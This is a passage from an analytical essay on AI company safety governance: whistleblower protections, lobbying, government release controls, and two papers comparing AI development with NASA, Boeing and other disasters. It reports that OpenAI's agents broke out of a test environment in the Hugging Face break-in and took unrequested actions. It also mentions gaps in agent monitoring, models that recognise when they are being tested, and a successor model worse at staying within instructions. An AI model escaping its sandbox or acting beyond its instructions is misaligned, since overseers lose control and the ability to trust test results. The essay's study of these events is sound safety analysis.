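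Kokotajlo had refused to sign. He told The New York Times that the shares he expected to lose were worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. His willingness to give them up is good evidence that he meant what he said. He believed in the power of AI as firmly as his former employers did, and later founded the forecasting group where Lifland works.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven of them from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published a letter entitled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to:

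- drop agreements that forbid criticism of risks
- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- let staff discuss risks openly
- refrain from punishing people who go public after other channels have failed

### Whistleblower protection now

California's act meets some of these requests. It forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports, give each person who uses it monthly updates, and brief directors on the reports every quarter. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

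The protection is narrow, covering employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a product engineer who notices something alarming may not qualify. Outside contractors, as Morton Thiokol's engineers were to NASA, would not qualify either. The protection covers reports to the authorities and to people inside the company, but gives no general right to talk to newspapers. Leike's complaint that his team lacked computing power would probably not have counted, because it concerned priorities rather than a specific danger.

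Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill in May 2025 to protect AI employees who report dangers as well as lawbreaking. In the European Union, protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act was due to begin in August 2026. OpenAI has published its policy on raising concerns, and Anthropic's safety policy provides for anonymous reports that the company is breaking its own rules. These measures depend on the people who receive the reports acting on them. David Lochridge had a legal right to complain about OceanGate, but the agency that received his complaint never began its investigation.

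Dissent has also become more respectable. In 2026, staff across the industry signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for coordination on the speed of AI development. Axios reported that all the leading companies had signed too, and Anthropic said on its blog that some of its senior leaders had. But employees take no risk by signing a letter their employer agrees with, so it is weak evidence of what would happen to someone who objected to a particular launch.

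### Testers, investigators and access

Outside testers depend on AI companies for access. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some new models, compared with months for earlier ones. Access has improved since. Anthropic has begun to host what Amodei calls embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as an employee, and a White House accord on superintelligence has recommended similar steps across the industry. In October 2026 METR, an independent evaluation group, reported gaps in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and OpenAI has since extended the system.

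METR was able to publish criticism, and OpenAI acted on it, which counts in favour of voluntary access. But an evaluator who finds a fault at an AI company can report it but cannot make the company act, whereas Admiral Rickover's representative at the Shippingport power station had the authority to shut the plant down.

No outside body investigates AI accidents as the NTSB investigated Uber's fatal crash. At a round table in July, journalists asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about the Hugging Face break-in, and he said the company was still investigating. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that outside advisers and the board's safety committee were involved, and promised a technical report without giving a date. The report appeared promptly, about a month later on 26 August, but it was written by the company that had the accident.

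### Lobbying over AI laws

AI companies have both supported and resisted regulation. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Anthropic won amendments to the bill, then decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. It endorsed the milder act that passed a year later. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and Brockman were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund of more than $100 million that opposes strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. More recently OpenAI has backed four California bills, including ones on independent safety assessments and standards for auditors, and has called for global standards on when development should slow or stop.

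In October 2026, Politico published a leaked confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's draft would not have required outside evaluators to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

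Six weeks later Amodei proposed much stronger oversight. In the passages Lifland quotes, he wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license. He also wants the government to be able to block releases or internal training that present an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process. The leak and the criticism may have changed the company's position, or Amodei's essay may describe an ideal and the draft what the company thought Congress would pass. Historians of Plowshare waited thirty years for the letters that let them compare public and private positions, but here the comparison was possible after six weeks. It suggests that a bill's wording is better evidence of how much oversight a company will accept than an essay about principles.

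Companies may also like regulation because it burdens smaller rivals, and a company that already has an expensive testing system gains if the law requires one. But this motive doesn't easily explain Anthropic's draft, which would have made the rules lighter than the alternative.

### A voluntary arrangement that can stop a release

The strongest outside check on American AI companies has no clear legal form. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis on the legal site Lawfare described the result as a licensing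 system in practice. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

The government has shown that it can stop a model's release, whereas the AEC rarely stopped the industry it promoted. But without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials are acting on safety, trade or politics. Secrecy also prevents companies from designing models to meet the standard and the public from learning from the test results. Congress ended similar secrecy at the AEC in 1957 by making it publish its safety committee's reports.

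### Are AI companies drifting as NASA did?

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are prone to drift towards disaster even if everyone follows the rules. They extend Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster to Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

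Boeing wanted to match a new Airbus quickly, so it put larger engines on an old design and added software that pushed the nose down in certain conditions. During development Boeing gave the software more authority and let it rely on a single sensor. Engineers judged each change acceptable. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, had delegated much of the safety work to Boeing's own employees, and the agency's managers overruled objections from its engineers. When the sensor failed, the software repeatedly forced the aircraft down.

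Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind these accidents and look for each in AI companies. Each has some support, and each meets a difficulty:

| Mechanism | Evidence they see in AI | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure shifts the burden of proof onto the cautious | Competition between companies and between the United States and China | OpenAI shelved a finished model weeks before launch |
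| Past success gives false assurance | Companies treat good test scores and quiet releases as proof of safety | OpenAI stopped some work after its first serious incident |
| Structural secrecy keeps bad news from decision-makers | Safety researchers resigned in public | People who resign in public have usually told their managers first |
| Independent oversight erodes | Companies define, test and enforce their own rules | There was almost no oversight to erode, and it has grown |

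The evidence for the table's first row is weaker than it looks. The paper argues that the burden of proof has shifted in a way "structurally identical" to what happened at NASA. But the works it cites for this are mostly theoretical, including a mathematical model of an AI race and a philosopher's book from 2014. None of them traces a release decision inside a company the way Vaughan traced launch decisions through NASA's files.

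Barkett and colleagues concede that they have no "smoking gun", and that resignations and rewritten policies could also mean that companies are learning. To tell the difference, they propose looking at when companies change their rules. Companies that are learning should change them after new information about safety, but if deviance is becoming normal, the rules should loosen after moves by competitors.

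By that test the record is mixed. OpenAI's 2025 clause about rivals and Anthropic's 2026 rewrite both loosened the rules for competitive reasons. OpenAI added restrictions in August 2026 after an accident and worrying test results. Anthropic's delay in November came without a prior accident, after a rival had already slowed down. Four changes at two companies are too few to support a conclusion, but researchers could apply the test to every published revision.

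Their recommendations follow from the cases:

- Safety staff should report to people who do not answer for launch dates, and should be able to stop a launch without those people overruling them.
- Companies should answer safety objections in writing, and need fresh evidence of safety for each new generation of models.
- Outside evaluators should have funding and access that do not depend on the developer, and freedom to publish.
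- AI should have an accident investigator like the NTSB, and an anonymous, no-fault system for reporting incidents like the one that pilots use.

Naval Reactors already worked in much this way, except for the freedom to publish, and would have been a better source for these ideas than three disasters.

### Six lessons from other industries

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that accidents come from whole systems of software, staff, incentives and institutions, and can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. In their view, developers who test a model and then call it safe have studied the wrong thing. The title adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book about car safety, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and AUC is a common score for how well a model sorts cases.

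They name six mistakes that organizations keep making: underestimating risk, rewarding growth over safety, working in a permanent rush, discouraging bad news, assuming that safe parts make a safe system, and pushing blame down to operators. Their most vivid example is Silicon Valley Bank. When a test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank, its risk staff changed the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, the bank collapsed after selling bonds at a loss. NASA made a similar mistake when it chose a failure estimate of 1 in 100,000 over the boosters' actual record.

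The Hugging Face break-in fits their argument well. The agents' behaviour was one cause, but the agents could do harm only because their test environment had ways out and OpenAI had not applied its monitoring to all such work. Many of the company's fixes, such as stronger isolation and fewer shared services, changed the system around the models.

Like Susan Silbey, Kroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can install a safety culture. They recommend professional critics but point out that an official dissenter without independence, information or influence only makes a process look rigorous. In experiments, people assigned to argue against a plan have had limited effect.

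The most useful example is site reliability engineering, which Google and other companies use to run large websites. It gives each service an error budget. If a service promises to work 99.9 per cent of the time, it may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up that time, engineers can hold back new features until it is stable again. Executives can overrule them but have to justify it afterwards. The method works because managers agree to the limit before they know which launch it will delay. An AI company could likewise fix in advance how often a model may deceive users or exceed its instructions in a given test.

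The paper also describes the woman whom Uber's car killed as a bicyclist, though she was on foot. It uses Chernobyl to show that accidents can happen with no faulty component, although investigators blamed a reactor design that specialists already knew was dangerous. Kroll and colleagues dismiss the question of risk from AI itself almost without argument, because they think that it distracts from present harms and that its advocates ignore safety science. Yet the agents at OpenAI took actions that nobody had asked for, and a safety engineer has to treat that as a hazard whatever one thinks of the philosophical arguments about AI risk.

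### What disasters alone can't show

Both papers choose cases because they ended badly. Suppose that 100 organizations run dangerous technologies, ten have a disaster, and nine of those ten have a rushed culture. An investigator who studies only the disasters will conclude that rushing is dangerous, but whether it is depends on how many of the 90 safe organizations are also rushed. If 80 are, the risk is about 10 per cent with a rushed culture and 9 per cent without one, so rushing hardly matters. If only nine are, the risk is 50 per cent with a rushed culture and about 1 per cent without one.

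Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how the mechanisms operate and "not how often they end in failure". They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail. If these dynamics are present in nearly every organization, including those that never have an accident, finding them at OpenAI would be weak evidence that it will have one.

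### Where the analogy breaks

NASA's engineers could measure O-ring erosion in thousandths of an inch and compare it with a limit, but AI companies have no agreed unit of danger and hardly any failure rates that others accept. A model's score depends on who wrote the test, and some models can recognise when they are being tested. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems, but within a month OpenAI found that Astra's planned successor was worse at staying within its instructions.

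That reversal weakens any argument from past success. The Falcon 9's 300 successful launches in a row are evidence about the next one because the rockets were much alike, but each new AI model is to some extent a new machine. Even if ten models were identical in the relevant ways and none caused a catastrophe, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of catastrophe per model was below about one in four.

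AI developers also have few accidents to learn from. Nuclear regulators had Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island, and the US Navy had the loss of the submarine Thresher. The Hugging Face break-in is the nearest equivalent for AI, and it was small enough to learn from. Barkett and colleagues worry that a large AI failure might leave people unable to work out what happened or to recover.

The most important difference between AI companies and the earlier industries is that AI leaders warn of the danger themselves. Several companies also employ large teams to study how their products could go wrong. Barkett and colleagues grant this but think that awareness isn't enough if the organization stays the same. Elon Musk's record supports their view. He has warned about AI for more than a decade, but in July 2025 his company xAI launched its Grok 4 model some weeks before publishing a safety report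 on it.

Vaughan's theory explains how people stop noticing a risk, but an executive who describes a risk in an essay and then approves the next training run has noticed it and accepted it. Better reporting channels and new safety evidence may not change that decision, because the executive already knows about the risk. The people who would bear the risk have so far had little say beyond California's disclosure rules, the government's unpublished tests and the companies' own promises.
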